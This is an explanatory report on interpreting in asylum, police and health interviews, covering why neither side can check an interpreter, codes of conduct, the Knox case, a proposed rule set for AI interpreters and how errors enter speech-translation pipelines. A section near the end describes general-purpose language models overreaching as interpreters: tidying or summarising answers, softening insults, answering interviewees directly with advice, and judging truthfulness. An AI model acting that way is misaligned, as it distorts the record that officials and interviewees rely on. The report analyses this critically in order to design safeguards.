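# AI interpreters in asylum, police and other official interviews: fidelity, error detection and accountability

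## Interpreted interviews and why neither side can check the interpreter

In an interpreted interview, an official questions someone who does not share the official's language, and an interpreter translates what each says to the other. Asylum authorities, police forces, welfare offices and health services all hold such interviews. The interpreter has traditionally been a person, in the room or on a telephone or video link. Some public bodies now use an AI interpreter, a system that translates speech in one language into speech or text in another during a live conversation. With either kind of interpreter, the official and the interviewee (an asylum applicant, suspect, witness, victim or person seeking a service) each act on a version of the other's words that they cannot compare with the original.

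In an invented example, an officer is interviewing a man who says that a militia in his town threatened to kill him. She asks in English whether he reported the threat to the police. He answers in his own language, "I could not go to the police," and the interpreter translates this as "I did not go to the police." The officer types the sentence and asks where he went instead. He says he went to his uncle's house. The interpreter translates both that question and his answer correctly.

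The man said that he had no way of turning to the police, but one word has changed and the record now shows that he did not try. The difference may decide his claim. *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures* (Good, 2025) points out that applicants must have exhausted the protection available in their own country before they qualify as refugees, and that they often do not know this is why an officer asks such a question. So the man has no reason to say more. Neither he nor the officer has any reason to stop, because she gets a grammatical English answer to her question and he hears a next question that follows naturally from what he said.

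The man's answer is a turn, which is one stretch of speech by one party that the interpreter puts into the other language before the other party replies. The English sentence is the rendition of that turn. Fidelity is the degree to which a rendition keeps the content, certainty, tone and intent of the original, with nothing added or left out. A critical error is one that could change a decision, a right or a person's safety. Using "did" instead of "could" is a critical error, even though most of the sentence is correct. Losing a negation or changing a date would be another.

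Greta Esposito, a doctoral student at Lancaster University writing for the security research centre CREST, ran the transcripts of two police interviews through Google Translate. One speaker had said "it could have been me", meaning that they might have been the murder victim. The Italian output meant "I could have done it". An attentive reader of Italian might have queried this, but only because the speaker went on to say that the murder could have happened to them, and that part was translated correctly.

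### Modes of interpreting

*Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), the vocabulary of the international standards body ISO, defines translation as producing written text or sign language, and interpreting as turning spoken or signed information into speech or sign. In everyday speech, people call both "translation". ISO's definition of interpreting includes conveying the original's register, roughly its degree of formality, as well as its meaning. An AI interpreter that shows its rendition on a screen combines features of interpreting and translation, since it starts from live speech and ends in text.

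Interpreters work in two main modes. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter translates when the speaker pauses; in simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking. Simultaneous interpreting usually needs a booth and headphones, although the interpreter may instead sit beside the listener and whisper. The European Commission's *Conference interpreting types and terminology* lists this whispered variant separately.

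Official interviews mostly use the consecutive mode. The EU asylum agency's *Practical Guide on Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* (2024) recommends that interpreters use the short form, rendering one or two sentences at a time, which makes names, places and dates easier to retain. UK asylum appeals mix the modes. Good describes court interpreters who handle questions and answers consecutively and are supposed to whisper the lawyers' exchanges to the appellant as they happen, though judges sometimes ask them to stop because the sound is distracting.

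An interpreter told Good that people do not naturally speak in fragments, and that applicants who have to speak in short turns lose their thread and say less than they meant to. Part of the account can therefore be lost before it is interpreted, and even a perfectly accurate interpreter could not restore it.

### What the interviews decide

The UK process begins with a screening interview, which collects basic personal details. The substantive interview comes months or years later. *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), the Home Office's instructions for its interviewing staff, says this interview should gather enough evidence to determine the claim fairly. Officers are to draw out and test that evidence, judge whether the applicant's statements are credible, and let the applicant explain anything that looks inconsistent. Those statements are often the only evidence, since people who flee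 seldom carry proof of why they fled. EUAA warns that most applicants get a single personal interview to make their case. The government's page for applicants, *Claim asylum in the UK*, tells them to mention everything they want the caseworker to consider. Leaving something out can count against them, and the English record does not show whether the applicant or the interpreter left it out.

A police interview produces an account that investigators and prosecutors use to decide whom to pursue and what to charge. The interview does not decide guilt, but a court may hear the account later. An interview with a victim or witness may determine whether there is an investigation at all.

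Welfare interviews decide whether someone receives money, housing or care. In a health interview, the clinician takes the history used for diagnosis and treatment, and the patient agrees to the treatment or refuses it. These settings often have some evidence that does not pass through the interpreter, such as a bank statement, a scan or a blood test, and it may expose a mistake. This is an advantage over the asylum interview, but only for facts that such evidence can show. A clinician may know about an allergy only from what the patient says, and a mistake about it can cause harm within minutes.

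### Who knows what

Judging fidelity requires comparing the original statement with the interpreter's rendition. The speaker knows only the original, and the listener knows only the rendition. They switch roles with the next turn, but neither ever knows both versions of the same turn, which limits what each can check.

Speakers can make their own words easier to interpret, and they can repeat a point in a different form. They may also catch a name or a number in the other language. But they rely mainly on the reply to tell whether they were interpreted correctly. If the officer's next question makes no sense, something has gone wrong. This check catches only errors large enough to derail the conversation. In one interview that Esposito describes for CREST, an officer asked in Italian what a woman had said about someone called Amanda, and the interpreter asked in English whether the woman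 had said anything about Amanda. The officer's wording assumed that she had. An interviewee can answer the English question sensibly, and the officer can take the answer as a response to the Italian one, without either learning that the interpreter dropped that assumption.

Listeners can judge whether a rendition is coherent and whether it agrees with earlier answers or documents, and they can ask again. But when they find a mistake, they cannot tell who made it. Good watched a government representative cross-examine a Tamil man about when he had reached Colombo. The man said 21 September 1999, but the record of his interview had August. When pressed, he went back and forth between the two months and finally said he must have forgotten. Good attributes the discrepancy to the Tamil month of Avani, which runs from mid-August to mid-September, so one interpreter may render it as "August" and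 another as "September" while the applicant says the same thing each time. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because nobody recovered the man's original words at the interview. Still, the case shows how an inconsistency between two interpreters can count against the interviewee, whose credibility is at issue in the hearing.

Neither interpreter in that example may have made an error in the ordinary sense, because each month is a defensible translation of Avani. Good gives similar examples involving kinship terms and body parts. Tamil, for instance, has one basic word for both foot and leg, which matters when an official compares an account of torture with the position of a scar.

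Omissions are worse for the listener than contradictions, because a contradiction at least prompts a question. An officer who never hears a detail doesn't know to ask about it, and the interviewee has no reason to repeat something they have already said.

Officials' standard check on the interpreting is to ask the interviewee whether they understand the interpreter. A sincere "yes" means that what the interpreter said in the interviewee's language made sense, but not that it was correct. It also doesn't show whether the interpreting in the other direction, which ends up in the record, was accurate or even intelligible. UK immigration judges work from a script in which the appellant tells the interpreter how they travelled to court that morning, but Good cites practitioners who observe that the same interpreter may then have to interpret an explanation of Marxist ideology. Durdiyeva, writing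 for the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, describes a case in which the Upper Tribunal found that a judge had been wrong to expect an applicant who spoke no English to vouch for the accuracy of the interpreting. That seems plainly right, since the applicant was the person least able to judge it.

Someone who speaks both languages could compare the two halves of the exchange, but an independent observer who can do this is rarely present. Good gives this as one reason why interpreting is seldom challenged during hearings. An applicant's lawyer can sometimes attend the Home Office interview and bring a second interpreter, but neither may comment until the end, and the cost discourages it. Good noticed most of the misunderstandings he reports in Tamil cases because he could follow the Tamil, so he may have missed others in cases involving other languages. Even a listener who speaks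 both languages can miss a problem, as a Tamil-speaking solicitor seems to have done when he sat through the exchange about Colombo.

### Why a fluent rendition misleads

When two people share a language, the listener hears the speaker hesitate, start again or choose an odd word, and takes these as signs of doubt or distress. An interpreter produces a new sentence, and how smooth it sounds depends on how well the interpreter speaks the listener's language. It may not include the speaker's hesitations.

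Human interpreters sometimes smooth speech deliberately. One told Good about "brushing up" what appellants said, for fear that listeners would blame the interpreter for the bad grammar. The same interpreter then saw the danger that applicants who sounded orderly at the interview would sound disjointed on appeal if someone else rendered them more literally. Good also cites an exchange from Pöllabauer's research on Austrian asylum interviews, in which an official asked an applicant for the name of a river after he had already said that he did not know it. The applicant, exasperated, insisted that he was telling the official he did not know the name. The interpreter said, "I don't know the name." This rendering was fluent and accurate in content, but it lost the applicant's exasperation and his reminder that he had been asked before.

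Such losses deprive an asylum officer of evidence, even if they seem merely stylistic. EUAA treats the order in which an applicant says things, the level of detail and the manner of speaking as relevant to the case.

According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, fluent machine translations can also contain errors that people who do not speak the language cannot detect. It mentions a reported case in which an automated system changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's testimony and the authorities refused her claim. This second-hand report in an opinion piece is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but it illustrates how they can go unnoticed, because a sentence can be as fluent with "we" as with "I".

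A lack of fluency can also mislead. A faithful rendition of a confused answer sounds confused, and the listener may well suspect the interpreter of error. A listener who judges accuracy by smoothness will sometimes trust the less accurate of two renditions.

### What changes when the interpreter is an AI system

This problem predates AI. EUAA describes the human interpreter as "the only person in the room not experiencing a language barrier", and says applicants may therefore see the interpreter as able to withhold, distort or invent information. Officers depend on the interpreter in the same way. Public Law Project's *Cultural Linguistic and Procedural Barriers* (2026), which draws on 271 decisions of the UK's Upper Tribunal, treats cultural and linguistic understanding as a matter of procedural fairness in asylum and immigration cases generally. Replacing a human interpreter with an AI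 one still leaves both sides unable to check the interpretation, and it removes or alters several things that have made this tolerable.

One is professional standing. ISO defines an interpreter as a "person who interprets", and the institutions around interpreting also assume that the interpreter is a person. People qualify, join registers and sign codes of conduct such as the Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance (accessible)* (2026). These arrangements give an officer who cannot judge a rendition some grounds for trusting the interpreter, though they do not prove that the rendition is right. They also give the interpreter a professional registration that can be withdrawn, which an AI interpreter does not have.

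With an AI interpreter, there is also no person to question afterwards. A human interpreter can say at the outset that they don't understand the interviewee's dialect well enough, and can explain later that the interviewee said "Avani" and that they chose to translate it as "August". But Good finds that interpreters may hide difficulties in understanding because admitting them looks like incompetence, and complaints made after a hearing generally fail. Even so, a human interpreter has understood both sides and can give an account of what happened between them, whereas an AI interpreter leaves at most a recording or a log.

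The third change concerns repetition, which has both benefits and drawbacks. A UK asylum case that reaches appeal passes through at least three human interpreters (at the screening interview, the substantive interview and the hearing). Good estimates that the number is frequently five or more when witness statements and medical examinations are included. Interpreters choose different words, which creates false inconsistencies, as when Avani is rendered as "August" at one stage and "September" at another. If one AI system served every stage and always rendered it as "September", the applicant would benefit because that inconsistency would disappear.

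Suppose the system regularly turns a particular dialect's "could not" into "did not". The interview, the witness statement and the hearing would all contain the same error, and their agreement would look like corroboration. There would be no disagreement between interpreters to prompt someone to check the original words. The fault would also affect everyone who used the same expression in an interview run on the same system, whereas a human interpreter's bad habit affects only the cases that interpreter works on. An authority that discovered the fault could in principle review all the affected interviews, if it knew which system had been used in each one and had kept the original speech.

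## What an interpreter may and may not do

Neither side can check the interpreter's version against the original, so both rely on the interpreter to do a known job and nothing more. Public bodies define that job in codes of conduct. The Home Office sets the code for UK asylum interviews and published version 6.0 on 24 February 2026. The code binds both the freelance interpreters on the department's own panel and those supplied by outside contractors. To join the panel, an interpreter must be on the National Register of Public Service Interpreters (NRPSI) or hold one of several listed qualifications, although the department can make an exception for someone who proves enough hours of work.

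### Duties in the Home Office code

Interpreters must render everything the officer says verbatim, and the claimant's answers "as verbatim as English allows". The qualification is necessary because grammar and word order differ between languages, so a word-for-word version would often be gibberish. Interpreters must add nothing, leave nothing out and not guess where an answer is going, even if the answer makes no sense or doesn't address the question. Making such an answer coherent could hide a sign that an earlier turn went wrong.

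Interpreters speak in the first person, saying "I left" and not "he says he left". They translate an insult with its closest equivalent and tell the officer if no exact one exists. They leave dates in the calendar the claimant used, unless the officer asks for a conversion. If both interpreters in Good's Colombo case had followed that rule and said "Avani", the apparent contradiction between August and September might not have arisen.

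Interpreters must both be and appear impartial. They must declare any connection with the claimant, including earlier work for the claimant's immigration adviser. They must never comment on whether the claimant is credible, and if an officer asks them to, they must refuse and report the request to the unit that manages interpreters. American codes for health interpreters contain similar rules against offering opinions or advice.

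Interpreters must keep what they hear confidential even after the assignment ends. They must sign a declaration under the Official Secrets Act, destroy their notes once they no longer need them and, when working remotely, sit alone in a private room in the UK. The Home Office also forbids them to use any form of AI or recording device during an assignment. This ban applies to freelance interpreters and would not stop the department from using its own AI interpreter.

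Interpreters may interrupt the officer on limited grounds: to correct a rendition, to deal with a request for clarification or to ask for a private conversation. They must tell the officer at once about any difficulty in interpreting. They may not ask their own questions, reword a question before the officer tells them to, or challenge how the officer runs the interview.

All of this communication goes to the officer. Interpreters should raise problems discreetly, in private where possible, and not in front of the claimant. This is sensible for a sudden illness or a complaint about the officer's behaviour, but it works badly for a doubt about meaning because it excludes the claimant, the one person who knows what they meant. NRPSI's *Code of Professional Conduct* takes a wider view of whom an interpreter works for. It defines the "principal" as the person or body that gives the interpreter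 the work "and/or" the end user, which on its face can include the interviewee.

The Home Office lists failing to interpret accurately and asking one's own questions as minor misconduct, alongside turning up late. Repeated minor misconduct can lead to monitoring or suspension. Deliberate misrepresentation is gross misconduct, as is breach of confidentiality, for which the Home Office removes the interpreter from the panel immediately. An applicant might reasonably think that a mistranslated answer can do as much damage as a leaked one. The ranking may reflect what a manager can prove, since a mistranslation, unlike a leak, usually leaves no evidence.

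### Neutral channel or participant

The code treats the interpreter as a neutral channel who adds nothing to the conversation, a picture many researchers reject. *The multiple roles of interpreters in asylum hearings in Italy* (Amato and Gallai, 2024) reviews some thirty years of research and finds that asylum interpreters rarely behave as the rules prescribe. They change the register, simplify the wording, recast information to bridge cultural differences and add explanations for one side or the other. Wadensjö's influential 1998 study described interpreters as active parties who coordinate the conversation. Pöllabauer, whose Austrian interviews supplied the exchange about the river, found that interpreters often acted as co-interrogators or sided with the officers, while also trying to stay on friendly terms with the applicant.

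Critics of the idea that an interpreter is a neutral channel point to lapses, but also to choices that are unavoidable. Someone has to decide when a speaker has said as much as the interpreter can retain, and stopping the speaker there affects what comes next. Someone also has to choose "foot" or "leg" when the original word covers both. An interpreter who may never speak in their own voice has to make these choices silently, so they don't appear in the official record. Tužinská, whom Amato and Gallai quote, observes that interview reports present statements as the interviewee's alone, although they come out of an interaction. In Italy the interpreter also translates the report aloud for the applicant before the applicant signs it, so an interpreter who misunderstood an answer during the hearing may repeat the misunderstanding when the applicant checks the report.

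Some researchers go further and want interpreters to take the applicant's side. Barsky argued in 1994 that interpreters should intervene on applicants' behalf and even embellish their claims. But some interpreters in a survey Fenton published in 2001 were reluctant to give up impartiality and feared pressure from applicants.

The parties cannot see what the interpreter does, which makes these interviews risky and is also the basis for defending the neutral channel. If an interpreter may improve an answer, the officer can no longer tell whose answer it is, and in an asylum interview the officer is judging the person who gave it. Letting interpreters help applicants also gives them room to do harm. Barsky's advocate and Pöllabauer's co-interrogator both act on their own view of how the case should go, and an applicant cannot choose which of them to get. A strict rule is also easier to check,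 because a reviewer with a recording can compare the interpretation with the original and identify what the interpreter added, while judging whether the interpreter helped appropriately is much harder.

The research shows that interpreters often depart from the neutral channel rule, but that does not show that they should. Amato and Gallai note that most of those working in asylum hearings were untrained bilinguals, which leaves open how far trained interpreters would depart from it. The critics do establish that no rule can remove choices about meaning or about when to stop a speaker. The Home Office code already allows for this by letting interpreters report difficulties and correct themselves, but it does not require them to tell both sides when they do.

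Pöllabauer and Topolovec, also cited in the review, describe the conduit role as one in which people view interpreters as machines that passively convey information. An AI interpreter isn't passive either, because it must choose between "August" and "September" and work out when a speaker has finished.

### Overreach in two cases

An interpreter overreaches by explaining, summarising, tidying, advising, answering or judging on their own account. This can happen within a rendition, as when Good's interpreter "brushed up" what appellants said, or in a separate remark of the interpreter's own. Both of the following cases involve separate remarks.

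InterpreMed, a blog for medical interpreters, retells a Fox 8 television report about an emergency call, apparently in New Orleans. A Spanish-speaking man had been shot in his car. The dispatcher struggled to understand him and brought in an interpreter within seconds. The man was bleeding heavily and losing consciousness, and the dispatcher had to reconnect the call several times. While the dispatcher was trying to get the man's address, the interpreter told the dispatcher that he was faking and that there was no real emergency. Paramedics reached the man, who survived but is paralysed.

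The dispatcher decides whether to believe a caller. Here the dispatcher had only the caller's voice, in a language the dispatcher did not speak, and the opinion of the interpreter, the only person on the line who understood both sides. The caller had little chance of contradicting that opinion, because it was given to someone else in a language he struggled to speak. A rule against interpreters judging truthfulness matters most in cases like this, when the listener has no other evidence. The account is second-hand and does not show that the remark delayed the ambulance or made the injury worse.

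The other case reached the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Amanda Knox, a 20-year-old American student, had been in Perugia for about two months when someone murdered her flatmate in November 2007. The BBC's *Amanda Knox's rights violated in Italy murder probe, ECHR says* quotes her as saying she understood Italian "maybe as well as a 10-year-old". Police questioned her without a lawyer during the night of 5 to 6 November. A police station employee, whom the judgment calls A.D., acted as interpreter.

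Officers confronted Knox with a text message she had sent to D.L., who ran the pub where she worked. She then accused him of the murder. She withdrew the accusation in writing within hours, but D.L. spent two weeks in custody before the authorities released him on the basis of an alibi. According to the Court registry's summary of *Knox v. Italy* (2019), her conviction and three-year sentence for falsely accusing D.L. had become final by the time Italy's Court of Cassation acquitted her of the murder in 2015.

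The full judgment in the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Knox c. Italie* (2019) reproduces the 2009 testimony of the interpreter, A.D. She said she had noticed that Knox was having trouble remembering. To show solidarity, she told Knox about an accident in which she had broken a leg and then, because of the trauma, lost all memory of what had happened. She called herself a "mediator", whose work included sensing a person's needs and translating those as well. According to Knox, the interpreter suggested that Knox too was traumatised and could not remember for that reason. Knox said that, with officers shouting at her to try harder, she began to imagine what she might have forgotten. A.D. told another Italian court in 2015 that she had surely made a mistake.

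The Court found unanimously that Italy had violated Knox's right to an interpreter as part of a fair trial. It held that A.D. had gone beyond her role as an interpreter by acting as a mediator and adopting a maternal attitude. It did not criticize her for mistranslation or find that her story caused the false accusation. The Court also relied on the Italian authorities' failures. Although Knox had complained about the interpreter, nobody assessed A.D.'s conduct or asked whether it had affected the case, and the police record did not mention the conversation between the two women. The Court considered that this initial failure undermined the fairness of the proceedings as a whole.

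The Court also did not object to A.D. simply because she worked for the police. It held that the Convention does not formally require interpreters to be independent or impartial, as long as they give the accused effective help and do not endanger a fair trial. The Home Office sets stricter requirements for its interpreters.

The file also shows that ordinary ambiguity can be as dangerous as overreach. According to the police record, Knox said she had answered D.L.'s message by saying they would see each other straight away. She testified that her Italian text, "Ci vediamo dopo", was her version of the English "See you later" and meant goodbye. An interpreter who noticed the two possible meanings would have had good reason to point them out, and could have done so without forming an opinion about the murder.

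### A specification for an AI interpreter

A.D. intervened as an interpreter by telling Knox a story that gave her a theory of the case. A warning about "See you later" would also have been an intervention, but it would have helped Knox and the officers settle what she meant. An AI interpreter needs rules that allow such warnings and exclude stories like A.D.'s. The rules proposed here start from the Home Office code and add a requirement to tell both sides.

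| Act | Rule | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a repeat | Allowed only if announced to both sides | State what it missed and ask the speaker to say it again |
| Flagging ambiguity | Allowed only if announced to both sides | Give the possible meanings and let the speaker choose |
| Explaining a cultural term | Allowed only if announced to both sides | Keep the original word, add a brief gloss and invite the speaker to correct it |
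| Simplifying | Forbidden | Render the question as asked; the officer can ask a simpler one |
| Softening an insult | Forbidden | Use the closest equivalent at the same strength |
| Repairing grammar | Allowed where the target language requires it; otherwise forbidden | Use normal word order, but keep broken sentences broken |
| Summarising | Forbidden | Stop an overlong turn openly and ask for shorter ones |
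| Commenting on truthfulness | Forbidden | Decline, even when the officer asks |
| Answering directly | Forbidden | Pass the question to the other party |

An announcement has to reach each party in their own language, and neither must mistake it for the other's words. Interpreters speak in the first person, so if an AI interpreter says "I don't understand" in English, the officer will assume that the interviewee does not understand. The system should refer to itself as "the interpreter", preferably in a different voice. The announcement should also go into the record, unlike the exchange between Knox and A.D., which was left out.

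An interpreter needs to tell the officer even when it asks someone to repeat something. People rarely repeat themselves exactly, and a man who first said "I could not go" may say "I did not go" the second time. An officer who knows he answered twice can ask about the difference. The system should also announce when it corrects an earlier rendition, rather than silently replace the sentence on the screen, because the officer may already have acted on the old one.

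The speaker can usually clarify an ambiguous word in seconds. For example, if a Tamil word can mean either foot or leg, the system tells both parties, and the applicant points to the right one. Cultural terms are harder because explaining them adds information that nobody in the interview has supplied, and that may be wrong for the speaker's region or family. The interviewee must hear any brief explanation the system gives the officer, because the interviewee is best placed to reject it. Anything longer should come from the interviewee, in answer to a question from the officer.

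Simplifying a question often does harm that is easy to miss. If an officer asks, "Did you seek protection from the authorities?" and the system turns this into "Did you ask the police for help?", an applicant who went to a local court would truthfully answer no, and the record would show that he sought no protection. The Home Office lets an officer direct a human interpreter to rephrase a question. An AI interpreter should not rephrase even when directed to, because the officer can supply the simpler wording, and the record will then contain the question that the applicant heard.

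An interpreter should not soften insults, because they may be evidence. The word a militiaman used may show that he attacked someone for their religion or sexuality, and a milder word could make persecution look like a quarrel. If the officer or the interviewee insults the other, the person insulted is entitled to know. Broken grammar can also be evidence of doubt or distress. The system has to reorder words to produce normal English, but it should not finish a sentence the speaker abandoned.

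Summarizing requires deciding what matters, which is the officer's job. It also removes the incidental details that officers use to test an account. When a turn gets too long, the system should interrupt openly. The applicant may lose their train of thought, but this is better than losing a detail without anyone knowing.

The ban on judging truthfulness should include indirect judgements, such as a score for stress or sincerity next to the translation. An officer would find it hard to ignore such a score, and the interviewee could not dispute it without seeing it. The system also should not answer questions itself. If an applicant asks "What happens if I leave that out?" and the system replies, the applicant has received legal advice that the officer did not give and may never hear about. If the officer asks the system what the applicant "really" meant, the system should put that question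 to the applicant instead of answering.

The hardest rule to specify is when the system should flag an ambiguity. Almost every sentence is ambiguous to some degree, and flagging everything would make the interview impossible. To flag only what matters, the system would have to judge what is relevant to the case, and a neutral interpreter is not meant to have that discretion. The public body can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which categories to flag, such as dates, family relationships and whether something did happen or could have happened. The system will still miss some ambiguities, but lawyers and reviewers will be able to inspect the choice of categories.

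Confidentiality rules also need technical equivalents. A human interpreter must keep what they hear within the Home Office and destroy their notes. For an AI interpreter, the first duty limits where speech may be sent and whether a supplier may use it for training. The duty to destroy notes conflicts with accountability, because errors can't be found if every record is destroyed. But the code addresses private notes, so it need not prevent the authority from keeping a secure official recording.

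### Why general-purpose language models tend to overreach

Developers first train a general-purpose language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give replies that people rate as helpful. Such a model can translate well, and a developer can turn it into an AI interpreter with little more than an instruction to translate. That instruction does not erase the earlier training, which rewarded several acts that the specification forbids.

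People tend to prefer replies that are clear, complete and well organised. A model trained on those preferences tends to straighten out a rambling answer, supply a missing connection or shorten a repetition. Most users want this, but in an interview it makes an applicant sound more orderly than they were. Training to avoid offensive language also makes a model more likely to replace a slur with a milder word or refuse to translate a graphic account of violence.

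A model may also answer an interviewee directly because the developer's instruction and the speech to be translated both reach it as text. When an interviewee says "Please tell me what I should do now", the model will usually translate the sentence, but it could treat it as a request and answer it. A translation system trained only on sentences paired with their translations is less likely to start giving advice, although it can still tidy or distort what was said, as the "I could have done it" example from Google Translate showed.

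A.D. believed that her job included sensing what Knox needed and responding to it. Developers train AI assistants to do something similar, and most users want it. An interviewee may want it too, especially when frightened, which makes the behaviour hard to recognise as a fault.

These tendencies follow from how developers train such models, but they are not enough to predict how often a given system will overreach in a real interview. An ordinary test conversation may be of little help, because polite, grammatical sentences give the system few occasions to overreach. A useful test would include an insult, an abandoned sentence, an answer that does not fit the question, an implausible claim and an appeal for advice. The officer would also ask the system whether the interviewee is lying.

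## How an AI interpreter turns speech into speech, and where errors enter

An AI interpreter can keep strictly to its role and still get the words wrong. Its design largely determines which mistakes it tends to make and whether anyone can trace them afterwards. A chained, or "cascaded", system passes each turn through separate programs that recognise speech, translate text and produce speech. A direct model converts speech in one language into text or speech in another without first writing out the original words. A speech-capable language model is a general-purpose language model extended to take audio as input.

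An invented answer from an asylum interview illustrates the chain. The officer asks an Afghan woman whether her uncle was at home when armed men came to the family's house. She answers in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. She says "Fekr mekonam", pauses, and continues "kākāyam pānzdah-e Asad khāna nabud", meaning "I think my uncle was not at home on 15 Asad." The answer contains a hedge ("I think"), a kinship term (*kākā*, a father's brother), a date in the Afghan solar calendar (about 6 August) and a negation (the *na* in *nabud*, "was not"). In this example the AI interpreter makes several mistakes in one answer, whereas a good system would usually make one of them or none.

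### The chain, step by step

Language identification software labels the language from a few seconds of audio, and the label determines which recogniser and translator the system uses. Identification is least reliable with very short answers, people who mix languages, and closely related varieties. An officer can often choose the language from a menu instead, but may choose the wrong one. Suppose a Dari speaker's language is labelled "Persian (Iran)". Dari and Iranian Persian share most of their grammar, so there is no obvious sign of the mistake. But Asad is a month in the Afghan calendar, whereas Iranians use other month names and know Asad mainly as a man's name. *Kākā* means "paternal uncle" in Dari but "brother" in parts of southern Iran.

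The system also has to detect, from continuing audio, where a turn ends. Simple detectors wait for a fixed length of silence. A short wait cuts off people who pause to think, while a long one slows every exchange and may run two people's turns together. The woman pauses after "Fekr mekonam" to recall the date, and the system treats those two words as her whole answer. Because they come straight after a yes-or-no question, it translates them as "I think so," although she was about to say the opposite.

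Speech recognition converts the audio of each turn into text in the same language. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, which Harrington submitted to a House of Lords committee, explains that a recogniser calculates the most probable sequence of words for a set of sounds. It can therefore turn a broken-off word into a complete one. In data Harrington was working with at the University of York, a speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the recogniser's output was "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." In the Dari answer, *khāna* ("house") ends with the same syllable that begins *nabud*. The recogniser merges the two and outputs *khāna bud*, "was at home". This is an ordinary Persian phrase, and the translation program receives only the text, so it cannot check the audio for the missing syllable.

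Translation turns that text into text in the other language. Typical failures involve ambiguous words, names, idioms and pronouns. Poor formatting from the previous step also causes errors. *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026) reports that restoring punctuation between recognition and translation raised a Nepali-English chain's score by 4.90 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. In the example, the wrong language label now leads the program to read *Asad* as a person's name and *kākā* as "brother", so it produces "My brother was at Asad's house on the fifteenth." Persian word order does not really support this reading, but developers train translation programs to produce likely sentences, and this one is likely in English.

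Speech synthesis turns the translated text into audio. It can mispronounce a name, read a numerical date in the wrong order or stress the wrong word. If a language has no synthetic voice, the interviewee has to read the translation, so someone who cannot read has no access to it.

| Step | Correct output | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Dari | Persian (Iran) |
| End of turn | One turn, including the pause | Two turns, cut after "Fekr mekonam" |
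| Speech recognition | *khāna nabud* (was not at home) | *khāna bud* (was at home) |
| Translation | "I think my father's brother was not at home on 15 Asad." | "I think so." "My brother was at Asad's house on the fifteenth." |
| Speech synthesis | The correct sentence, with her hesitation | The two wrong sentences, in an even voice |

So the officer hears, "I think so. My brother was at Asad's house on the fifteenth." This sounds like a direct answer with a detail added, but the interpreter has placed the uncle at home, turned a hedge into agreement and dropped the month from the date. If the officer asks who Asad is, the woman's confusion may expose the mistake. Otherwise, the record will indicate that her uncle was probably there, although she may have said in an earlier interview that he was away.

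Engineers call this error propagation. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) lists it among the inherent limitations of chained systems. Developers still use these systems widely because each part can be improved or replaced separately. In the example, the translation program worked from a damaged transcript and a wrong label, so even a better program would have lost the negation.

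### Designs that skip the transcript

Direct models avoid one cause of that failure because they don't first convert the original speech to text. In principle they can also use the speaker's intonation to settle what a sentence means. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) distinguishes chained systems from direct models by whether they produce a transcript on the way to the translation. The lack of a transcript is a serious loss in an official interview. With a chained system, a reviewer who reads Dari could find *khāna bud* in the transcript, compare it with the recording and see that recognition failed. With a direct model, the reviewer has only the recording and the English. Running a separate recogniser on the recording would produce a transcript, but not the one the translation came from.

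A transcript offers only limited protection, because even people who know the language overlook mistakes. Harrington's group gave participants automatic transcripts to check against the audio. One recogniser had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", changing a denial into an acknowledgement, and only 40% of participants corrected it. Harrington attributes such misses to priming, in which reading a word leads people to hear it.

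Speech-capable language models also work from the audio. A developer can instruct one to output a transcript as well as a translation, but the model generates that transcript too, so it may not show how the model arrived at the translation. These models can use the earlier conversation to help interpret ambiguous words. Like other general-purpose models, they also tend to answer what people say or tidy it up instead of just translating it.

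The most useful comparison of the designs is *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 systems on 13 language pairs: 12 chains, four direct models and six speech-capable language models. It measured translation into text under nine conditions, including noise, accents, mixed languages and emotional speech. Chains were the most reliable overall. The best speech-capable language models matched or beat them in several conditions, and direct models without a language model lagged behind both. Native speakers also rated one leading system of each design on a smaller set, and the average scores out of 100 were close: about 82 for the chain, 80 for the speech-capable language model and 78 for the direct model.

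*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) provides further support for chains. It describes a team that chose one partly because chains had performed best in the previous year's round of an international evaluation campaign. But Papi and colleagues tested English, Chinese and six European languages, for which developers have plenty of training data, so we can infer little from their results about Dari or Tigrinya. They also limited the main comparison to openly available models of moderate size, so a newer commercial system may do better.

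Direct models sound better than chained systems. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), two direct models translating out of English scored 4.32 and 3.65 on an automatic measure of speech quality, against 2.66 and 2.41 for two chained systems. The same benchmark found that chained systems were vulnerable to errors carrying over from one stage to the next. A pleasant voice is easier to follow, particularly for a tired or frightened interviewee, but it does not make the translation more accurate.

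### Omission, substitution and hallucination

An omission leaves out something the speaker said, as when the recogniser dropped *na*. A substitution replaces it with something else, such as "brother" for "uncle". A hallucination is fluent output with no basis in what anyone said. Later steps can change one kind of error into another, so the error an officer sees may differ from the original one. For example, the dropped *na* was an omission in Persian but became a false statement in English.

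Substitution errors are dangerous when the wrong word makes sense in context. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran a recogniser on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Of those, 32.4% changed the meaning considerably but still made sense in context. That is about two such words in every hundred, or two or three a minute at normal speaking speed. Nearly two-thirds of these substitutions also sounded like the original word, so a checker listening quickly could miss them. The researchers had edited each recording to contain only one voice, which makes recognition easier than in most real interviews.

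Omissions happen easily when people talk at once. Harrington has seen recognisers leave out overlapping speech that a human listener could easily make out, and sometimes the sentences next to it. Speech-capable language models may omit more than other systems. In Papi and colleagues' native-speaker evaluation, annotators marked ten omissions in the speech-capable language model's output, six in the chain's and five in the direct model's, but these counts are too small to establish a general difference.

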